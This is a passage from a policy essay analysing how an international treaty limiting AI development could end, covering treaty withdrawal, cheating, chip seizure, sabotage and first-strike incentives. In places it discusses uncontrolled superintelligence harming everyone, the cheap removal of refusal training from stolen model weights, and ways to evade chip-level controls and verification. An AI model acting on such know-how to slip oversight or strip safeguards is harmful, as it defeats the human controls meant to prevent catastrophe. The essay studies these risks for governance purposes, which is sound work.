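| 12 | Leaver departs without large clusters | Notice period ends, long after the breakout | A very large data centre begun at notice could open |
| Later | Rebuilding might take a decade or more | Outcome depends on protective action | Leaver can expand freely |

Scher and colleagues suggest that a world that had scrapped its AI chips and the means of making them would need a decade to rebuild them. A country that had given up its own chips and could not buy more would face a similar wait, though smuggling could shorten it.

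The 12 months' notice would therefore give the other members about three times as long as Finke's four months, but only if the departing member let the inspectors stay. Otherwise, the other members would have at most a few months to use sanctions, sabotage or force, and the chips' location would matter more than the length of notice. A host country could disconnect the chips in a day, but attacking chips inside a nuclear power's territory would be very dangerous.

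### Four ways to end

An agreement could end because it had achieved its purpose, a member left openly, a member cheated, or its members split into rival camps. Who controlled the important assets afterward would depend on how the agreement ended.

| Ending | Chips | Records | Models and expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned relaxation | Stay where they are, under inspection | Technical body keeps them up to date | Researchers return to restricted work, perhaps in a joint project |
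| Lawful withdrawal | Leaver gives up large clusters under the Scher draft but keeps them under Finke's | Leaver keeps what it has already received | Leaver keeps its researchers |
| Secret violation | Violator has hidden chips as well as declared ones | Other members have records they can no longer trust | Violator has a secret team and possibly a newer model |
| Rival blocs | Each bloc keeps those on its territory | Washington and Beijing each have a copy that is going out of date | Each bloc keeps its own |

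Planned relaxation is the safest ending because the inspectors would not have to leave. Members could raise the limit in steps and stop if something went wrong. But people who wanted to keep the limits could try to sabotage the process. For example, if members had agreed to relax the limits after a period without serious AI accidents, somebody could deliberately cause one. Companies that expected the limits to end could also prepare for it, as navies did when they designed new battleships before 1937. Scher and colleagues suggest a single global AI project under international monitoring as one condition for relaxing the limits. Finke warns that such a project could become powerful compared with any one member, which is close to Waltz's worry about a strong centre.

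A secret violation might use existing models rather than train new ones. Verification under the Scher draft focuses on the creation of new models, which is easier to detect than how existing ones are used. Scher and colleagues considered this adequate in August 2025, when available models did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. They warned that if AI could automate a large part of AI research, an agreement would also have to control how people used existing models. Newer models do much more of that research, so the draft would now need more intrusive inspections than it describes.

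The agreement could split into blocs without any country withdrawing. The United States and China would fund the technical body, and each would have a veto. If they stopped cooperating, the body's director could still tighten the limits in an emergency, but the changes would lapse after 30 days without the council's approval. Each of the two countries might keep enforcing the rules on its allies but stop applying them to itself.

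The outlines of two such blocs already exist. In July, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, Asia Times reports. Three days before the Shenzhen summit, the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad, according to AsiaOne.

A split would divide chip production very unevenly. Scher and colleagues estimate that Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and a single Dutch company makes the machines needed to print them. An American-led bloc would probably have most of this supply chain at first, but Taiwan, which China claims, would be by far its most exposed part. Scher and colleagues leave Taiwan's position open in their draft, but suggest in the commentary that it could accept inspections without formally joining, as it does for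 nuclear energy.

### Whether rivals would cheat from the start

Some critics think secret violations would begin as soon as the agreement took effect. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat. They say American courts would make American companies comply, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. They also argue that China would gain from anything that slowed the leader, because it is behind in advanced models and chips. They compare the cheating they expect with Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet record on nuclear treaties.

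Dodge and Hochberg also consider verification almost impossible. The same model can draft a legal brief or a fraudulent email, and an inspector who counts equipment could not tell which it was doing. Chips already get past export controls. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips. A review of public tenders also found 11 Chinese organisations seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. Dodge and Hochberg would therefore give up on a treaty and have the United States deny chips, tools and talent to its rivals.

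Scher and colleagues had already answered part of this, since they also assume each side will suspect the other of hiding chips. Their draft relies on physical inspections, national intelligence agencies, and asylum for whistleblowers. It mainly limits training, which needs many chips, rather than how people later use a model. They think a data centre with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

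On these figures, both sides seem partly right. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could break the 10²⁴ limit in under two weeks, so small-scale cheating would be easy, as Dodge and Hochberg expect. But the same cluster would need about 32 years for a run of 10²⁷ operations, and even 10,000 chips would need more than three years. To train at that scale sooner, a cheat would have to build something large enough to detect, link many hidden sites, or find a much more efficient way to train. The draft's research limits are meant to prevent the last two, but they are the hardest part to verify because a few researchers with ordinary computers might be able to do the banned research.

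Dodge and Hochberg offer more evidence that China could cheat than that it intends to. Germany and the Soviet Union did violate treaties, but Russia apparently stayed close to New START's warhead limit for years without inspections, probably because it saw little to gain by going far over. A government would be much more tempted to cheat if it thought superintelligence would bring it lasting dominance. Scher and colleagues reply that this dominance is an illusion, because a superintelligence that nobody can control would also threaten the country that built it. Their agreement depends on both governments believing this, which inspectors could not verify.

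Denying chips to rivals instead has a similar weakness. If governments cannot track chips well enough for a treaty, they will also struggle to keep them from China, and export controls do not put inspectors inside Chinese data centres. Dodge and Hochberg themselves cite estimates that the West's hold on the most important parts of the supply chain has a half-life of five to ten years. As that hold weakened, the United States would increasingly face a rival that made its own chips and had never agreed to limit how it used them.

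## Whether former members would scramble

Suppose an AI security regime had limited the United States, China and other countries for several years and then failed. Posen's argument would predict a scramble if the former members resembled the peoples of a fallen empire in five ways:

1. They had come to depend on the regime for their safety.
2. It left useful assets spread unevenly among them.
3. They could not tell each other's civilian AI from military AI.
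4. Whoever moved first would gain a lasting lead.
5. Nobody could believably promise to hold back.

Posen was writing about ethnic groups, and most writers on AI rivalry describe a race that no agreement has ever restrained. This section extends their arguments to the former members of a failed regime, so its judgements about what those members would do are inferences.

### Members that never disarmed

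When Croatia's government replaced Serb policemen in 1990, Serb villagers lost the men who protected them. China and the United States would lose much less if an AI regime failed, because they would still have armies, intelligence services and nuclear weapons. Strictly speaking, no anarchy would emerge, since the two countries would have been in anarchy with each other all along, as the naval powers were before 1936.

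*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects several views of how a race to build AI as capable as people would affect relations between states. One contributor is Fearon, whose 1998 model explained why a weakening minority may fight. He points to North Korea, which has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population. Before nuclear weapons, such a state would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless it had an ally. Its nuclear weapons now make it very dangerous to invade. By the same reasoning, a nuclear-armed member that fell behind in AI would not suddenly be open to conquest.

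Members without nuclear weapons would be in a worse position. A country that had scrapped its large chip clusters, on the understanding that nobody would build superintelligence, could need years to replace them. It would have lost something close to protection, but it could hardly lead a scramble and would more probably look for a protector, as Poland has since 2025.

Even the strongest members could come to depend on a regime in less obvious ways. If nobody had built a more powerful model for years, their engineers would have had no practice defending networks against one. The members might also have relied on inspectors for much of what they knew about each other. If they then lost the regime, they would be less sure of their safety than one would expect from their arsenals, though still far safer than a village in the Krajina was.

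### Assets that are hard to grab

Someone who took a rifle from a Yugoslav army depot could use it the same day, and its former owner no longer had it. Seized AI chips would take longer to put to use, and a country whose AI model was copied would still have the original. A country that seized another's data centre would need people who could run it, a steady supply of power, and software that still worked after the owner had cut off access. Moving the chips elsewhere would take even longer.

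The delay matters much less for chips that a member already runs at home. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, warn of a "compute overhang". An agreement that only checked what members did would leave them with large amounts of working compute, which they could switch to forbidden training as soon as the agreement ended. That compute would be more usable than an arms depot, but each member would already hold its own share.

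Model weights, the files that make up a trained model, are easier to take than chips. Copying them leaves the original in place, so a member need not hurry to take a model before somebody else does. Copying may also leave former members more evenly matched. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, mention the argument that espionage could make any lead short-lived.

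But the owner may never learn of the theft, which makes it harder to know how strong a rival is. A thief can also, for little money, remove the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. And a stolen model is most useful to a country with many chips to run it on, so copying would probably help the second-strongest member much more than the weakest.

The assets would therefore be unevenly spread, as Posen's argument requires, but most would be out of rivals' reach. The main exception could be any copies of members' models that the regime's monitoring body had collected, which would be the closest equivalent to a Yugoslav depot.

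### Telling civilian AI from military AI

Two other contributors to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, explain why AI is so hard to inspect. They argue that a technology is in a "dead zone" for arms control when its civilian and military uses look alike and it is used throughout much of the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors then have to look very closely to tell the uses apart, and because the technology is so widely used, what they see may expose secrets unrelated to the agreement. The civilian and military uses of nuclear technology look somewhat alike, but little else in the economy or the armed forces depends on it, so an inspector in a reactor learns almost nothing about the host's tanks or aircraft. An inspector who examined a leading AI model's training data and algorithms could learn a great deal about the host's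 industry and weapons.

AI may also make other weapons harder to recognise. A warship without a crew needs no cabins or life support, so it can look like a cargo vessel. An operator could turn a fleet of farm drones into scouts or bombers by changing its software.

Vaynman and Volpe believe that governments can reverse some of this. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in similar ways. Their armed forces later put the missiles in hardened underground silos, while their space agencies kept large liquid-fuelled rockets above ground. They did so for practical reasons, but it made the missiles easy to tell apart from the space rockets.

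They propose an AI cartel of leading states and companies that would make military systems recognisable. Members might put a cryptographic mark in every military model, run these models on special hardware and separate networks, and require them to explain their decisions. Members could then make these standards a condition for selling military AI to allies. Companies might join to win government contracts or to avoid exclusion from a market. American chemical firms had a similar motive for supporting the Chemical Weapons Convention, since staying outside it might have cost them $600 million a year.

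A mark can prove that a system is military, but a government that planned to deceive its rivals would leave it off, so an unmarked system could be military too. Catching the deception would require the searching inspections that the cartel is meant to avoid. In a footnote, Vaynman and Volpe say the cartel can succeed only if being first does not bring an overwhelming advantage, secret leads are short, and the rules do not expose companies' secrets. By that standard, the cartel would fail if former members already feared that the first mover would dominate the rest.

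The end of a regime would make this problem worse. Under a cap on training compute, members don't have to judge intentions, because a run above the cap is a violation whether its purpose is to design drugs or drones. The 1946 consultants took the same approach to uranium mines. Without the cap, a very large run would be lawful again, and rivals would have to guess its purpose.

### Whether the first mover would stay ahead

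Fearon argues that AI could cancel nuclear deterrence only if it made possible either a first strike that destroyed all of a rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. He thinks both are very unlikely. An attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stores at the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to work the first time, with no realistic way to test them together. The rival could add decoys, cut its command systems off from outside networks, or choose missile routes at random. If the attacker's missile defences became excellent, the rival could smuggle bombs into the attacker's country beforehand.

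He also argues that a country made several times richer by AI still could not safely invade a nuclear power. The need to manufacture new weapons and train people to use them would slow down even a brilliant inventor. He accepts that AI could help a state take less vital territory, and that his argument would fail if AI could achieve mind control.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. For nuclear rivals, it says, a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is larger than

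(*I* + (1 − π) × *D*) / π

where π is the chance of disarming the enemy, *D* is the damage from retaliation if the strike fails, and *I* is the cost of trying. With invented values of 1 for *I* and 100 for *D*, the prize must exceed 910 if the chance of success is 10%, but only about 12 if it is 90%. Nuclear powers therefore wait as long as they believe retaliation is likely. The paper assumes that the loser of an AI race would have no such second strike, because the winner would dominate it in every respect.

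Fearon disputes that assumption. His argument is the more convincing one for technologies we can now describe, but it is less secure for ones we can't. He doubts that it is useful to define a superintelligence we cannot conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to picture without being improbable, as was true of viruses before modern medicine.

Even if Fearon is right, former members might still scramble, because leaders act on what they believe. Karl Mueller, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that beliefs about AI matter more for stability than its actual progress. A government that wrongly thought π in the formula had risen from 10% to 90% would behave as if it had. Europe's armies similarly overestimated the advantage of attacking before 1914. AI companies encourage such mistakes when they try to attract investors by saying that AI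 will transform power, and Mueller advises the leading country not to oversell what its AI will do. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely but worries more about mutual fear in a severe crisis. The sudden end of an AI regime could be such a crisis.

### Promises of restraint

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if AI gave it the power to. They see two difficulties. The first is an extreme form of the commitment problem, since a penalty that seems huge today could look trivial to a country that AI had made vastly richer and stronger. The second is that intentions change as new leaders take office, and the prospect of dominance may also alter what current leaders want.

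Spending heavily to show good faith does not help much. A government that secretly wanted to dominate would gain even more than a peaceful one from avoiding a preventive attack, so it would be willing to spend just as much. Public promises are also weak. Voters may not punish a president for breaking his word to an adversary, and foreign governments may be unable to punish a state that has become more powerful than they are.

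Patell and Guest are more hopeful where rivals are unsure of the danger. A rival may doubt that AI can give any country decisive power, that the United States will get it first, and that the United States would use it to destroy others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rival thinks the first is 50% likely, and that each of the others is 50% likely if the ones before it are true. The chance of disaster is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. If a gesture of restraint lowers the third probability to 30%, the total falls to 7.5%, which might be just low enough to prevent an attack. If the rival were certain of the first two, the same gesture would only lower the danger from 50% to 30%.

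Former members of a failed regime would start from a worse position than Patell and Guest assume. They would have just watched a solemn agreement collapse, perhaps because one of them had broken it, so they would trust new promises less. Whatever had ended the regime might also have convinced them that somebody could gain decisive power.

### How much the first defector gains

Agreements differ in how much they reward the first member to break them. Aarne and Petrie compare two kinds, both of which rely on a proposed security processor built into AI chips. In a verification-based agreement, the processor proves to other members what each chip has been doing but does not stop the chip's owner from breaking the rules. In a ruleset-based agreement, the chip blocks forbidden computations, and no member can change the rules alone.

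They model a contest between two rivals. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each. Winning a race is worth *U*, and both losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are worth 0. An unrestrained race ends in catastrophe with probability *q*. If it does not, the side that defected first wins with probability *p*. The agreement is stable if

*U* × (1 − *q*) × *p* < 1

In their example, *U* is 1.5 and *q* is 10%. Defecting then pays only if the first defector has more than a 74% chance of winning. If *q* is above 1 − 1/*U*, which is one third here, defecting never pays, even for a side that is sure to win. (Aarne and Petrie print this threshold as 1/*U*, which does not follow from their formula.)

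The model asks whether a member would defect from an agreement that the other side means to keep. A member of a failing regime also has to consider that the other side may go first. Let *r* be the chance that it will. The following extension is not in their paper, and it ignores the possibility that both defect at the same moment. Waiting is worth

(1 − *r*) + *r* × *U* × (1 − *q*) × (1 − *p*)

The table keeps their values for *U* and *q*. The values for *p* are invented.

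| Agreement | First defector's chance of winning (*p*) | Value of defecting | Suspicion (*r*) at which defecting pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruleset that nobody can get round | 0.52 | 0.70 | Above 85% |
| Verification, quick detection | 0.55 | 0.74 | Above 66% |
| Verification, slow detection | 0.70 | 0.95 | Above 9% |
| Ruleset with a flaw that one side has found | 0.80 | 1.08 | At any level |

All but the last of these agreements are stable by the original formula. But where detection is slow, a member that wants to keep the agreement should break it once it sees even a one-in-ten chance that its rival will. This is close to Lake and Rothchild's point that people may arm while the state still stands. A rumour, a failed inspection or an election could end a regime with slow detection, whereas one with quick detection could survive a good deal of mistrust.

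Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable than one based on a ruleset, because members could respond to a violation almost immediately. A ruleset protects better against a sudden exit, since a member that wanted to leave would have to make new, unrestricted chips. But if one side found a software flaw that let it remove the restrictions on all its chips at once, its rival's chips would still be restricted.

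Verification also has a drawback. If it fails, the compute overhang could make the race that follows more reckless. If this raised *q* from 10% to 25%, members of the quick-detection agreement would stay in it until their suspicion passed 77%. Fear of a worse race would make them more patient, but they would be in greater danger if the agreement failed anyway.

These results depend on the assumption that losing is as bad as catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie accept that most governments would rather live under a rival than have AI destroy everyone. If losing is worth 0.3, defecting under slow detection is worth 1.03, and the agreement is no longer stable even without suspicion.

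### A danger to both sides

In Posen's cases, a group that won benefited from its victory. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race differs because the winner might lose control of what it had built. A superintelligence with the wrong goals could harm everyone without hostility, much as dam builders flood an anthill. In the model, this risk raises *q* and makes racing less attractive to both sides. It also gives each side a reason to want the other's AI to be safe, whereas Serb and Croat militias had no such interest in the safety of each other's rifles.

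This shared danger may still not stop a race. Officials who think losing the race would be unbearable may accept a considerable risk of losing control of AI, much as some people during the Cold War said they would rather be dead than Red. Others may think a lead would let them slow down later and make their systems safe. Rendall and colleagues also note that people trying to act responsibly will disagree about what is safe, so the least cautious actor may decide for everyone.

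In the model, this takes little disagreement. Under slow detection, a government that puts the chance of catastrophe at 30% values defecting at 0.74, while one that puts it at 2% values defecting at 1.03 and defects. The threshold below which governments defect is just under 5%. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median estimate of an outcome as bad as human extinction was 5%, so two governments could both consult respectable experts and end up on opposite sides of the threshold.

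A regime's success might lower these estimates. After several quiet years, officials could conclude that people had exaggerated the danger. Rendall and colleagues see this complacency in attitudes to nuclear weapons. A regime that ended after a serious AI accident would leave its former members much more frightened of AI, and perhaps readier to stay within the old limits without a treaty.

They also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence now, and warn that American talk of a race could provoke one. If they are right, former members' reactions would depend heavily on how officials and newspapers explained the regime's failure. Members would be more likely to scramble if they believed a rival had broken out than if they blamed a budget dispute.

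### Training, theft, seizure and attack

"Scramble" covers several actions, some much more likely than others. The ratings below assume that the United States and China keep most of their chips at home and have nuclear weapons.

| Action | Sudden breakdown | Gradual weakening |
|---|---|---|
| Resuming forbidden training | Almost certain | Likely, with preparations before the limits end |
| Stealing models and research | Very likely | Very likely |
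| Seizing another country's chips | Possible where a host holds them | Unlikely, because owners can bring them home |
| Covert sabotage | Likely | Likely if one side pulls ahead |
| Open attack on data centres | Unlikely | Very unlikely at first |

Resuming training would be the easiest step, since members would only need to change what their own chips were doing. It would also be the hardest to interpret, because companies would have commercial reasons to train larger models even if no government was afraid. Stronger evidence of a security dilemma would be a government paying for training that no company wanted, or moving training to secret sites.

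Spies already have reasons to steal from leading laboratories, even without a breakdown. Karl Mueller suggests that China might be content to follow the United States closely and copy its results, in which case attacking American laboratories would be self-defeating. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) finds that the United States lacks a clear policy for deterring theft and sabotage of AI, and calls for believable commitments to specific responses. The end of a regime would increase the incentive to steal, especially for members that had closed their own advanced laboratories.

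Seizure would mainly tempt a country that held chips belonging to someone else. The country would gain little if the chips needed regular permission from abroad to keep working, but it could still deny them to the owner. A slow decline would do more to prevent seizure than to prevent any other action, since owners who noticed the decline would move their chips or stop sending new ones.

A preventive attack is much less likely than resumed training but far more dangerous. Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that one would happen: leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not destroy a rival's programme, and neither nuclear power seems likely to start a war over an apparently harmless activity. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take the same risk if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving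 itself.

Some of those reasons for doubt would be weaker after a regime failed. Governments that had accepted painful limits on AI would no longer regard superintelligence as science fiction. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI would probably also be worried enough to enforce the restraint on others. That worry would not end with the treaty. Large training runs would no longer seem harmless, since governments had agreed in the treaty that they threatened everyone. The regime's register of chips would also give its former members the kind of target list that Schelling expected disarmed nuclear powers to keep.

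Members would find sabotage the hardest form of attack to deter. Karl Mueller explains that nobody could bomb American data centres anonymously, but a cyberattack, a corrupted employee or a faulty power supply might never be traced. Even when the victim finds the culprit, a threat of nuclear retaliation for such a small attack is not believable. Responding in kind may not work either, because a country that is behind might gladly accept damage to its own weaker programme in exchange for damaging the leader's. Small attacks could also escalate, particularly if the victim could not tell whether a larger one was coming.

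Gradual weakening makes most of these actions less urgent, as it has for American allies. But Fearon's older problem remains for a member that expects to fall steadily behind, so a slow breakdown could be calm for years and then become dangerous. The cause of the breakdown also matters. *The Closing Window* points out that an active conflict would make cooperation on AI extraordinarily difficult to rebuild and give both sides more reason to develop AI. If a war over Taiwan ended the regime, a calm period would therefore be unlikely.

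### Design features and their costs

Quick detection would do most to make an AI regime fail safely. It reduces the advantage of defecting first, which makes it reasonable to wait when a rival's behaviour is unclear. But it is intrusive, for the reasons Vaynman and Volpe give. Aarne and Petrie hope that chips could prove how their owners had used them without revealing what was in the computation. That technology would need years of work, and both sides would have to trust its design. It would also have to deal with chips that a government might claim to have lost while secretly using them.

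Rules built into chips would need a procedure in case members stopped agreeing. In one version that Aarne and Petrie describe, all the major powers have to sign each new set of rules, which lasts perhaps three months. If they didn't all sign a replacement, the chips would lock. This would prevent a rush to resume training by disabling everyone's chips together. But a member that had secretly freed its own chips from the rules could then refuse to sign and shut down everybody else's. Letting a majority extend the old rules would reduce this danger, though with only three signatories, two could still coerce the third. A less drastic alternative would restrict the chips to a short list of permitted uses, such as running models already known to be safe, but that would be technically very difficult.

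Holding chips in a third country, which Scher and colleagues also list as a safeguard, would give other members leverage over the chips' owner. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep using such chips remotely, but that the host could seize them at once if the United States attacked a rival. The value of the chips held abroad would have to grow as AI made the owner richer. A powerful owner might try to recover them by force, but it would then have to strike the host and the rival together, which is harder than striking either alone. The arrangement resembles the 1946 idea of spreading atomic plants among nations, except that the host would be holding property that belongs to the country it is meant to deter.

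Their more speculative proposals seem less useful for a regime that might collapse. One is a class of weapons that could fire only after an enemy had attacked. Rivals would have to verify that these made up most of a country's arsenal, and each side would have an incentive to fool the other. Another proposal would automatically disable a country's important computers if that country struck first. A false alarm, or one forged by an enemy, could then disable the computers of a country that hadn't attacked.

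Protecting data centres is simpler. Spare capacity, stronger security and better methods of tracing attacks make sabotage less rewarding, and Karl Mueller notes that such measures rarely threaten anyone else. However, they cost money and slow down the companies that have to adopt them. They also conflict with any plan in which countries reassure each other by leaving their AI vulnerable, as a hostage. Protection is probably the better choice for an agreement between nuclear powers, since each already holds the other's cities hostage.

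Sharing safety research would be easier than any of these. During the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about code locks for nuclear weapons, since an unauthorised Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. Rendall and colleagues likewise recommend sharing methods for keeping AI under human control. Some of those methods might also make a rival's systems more useful, so governments would have to choose what to release. Sharing them would make a race less likely to end in catastrophe for both sides, even if both still wanted to win. Washington and Beijing could begin without a treaty, and a member that left a later treaty could not take back the knowledge it had shared.
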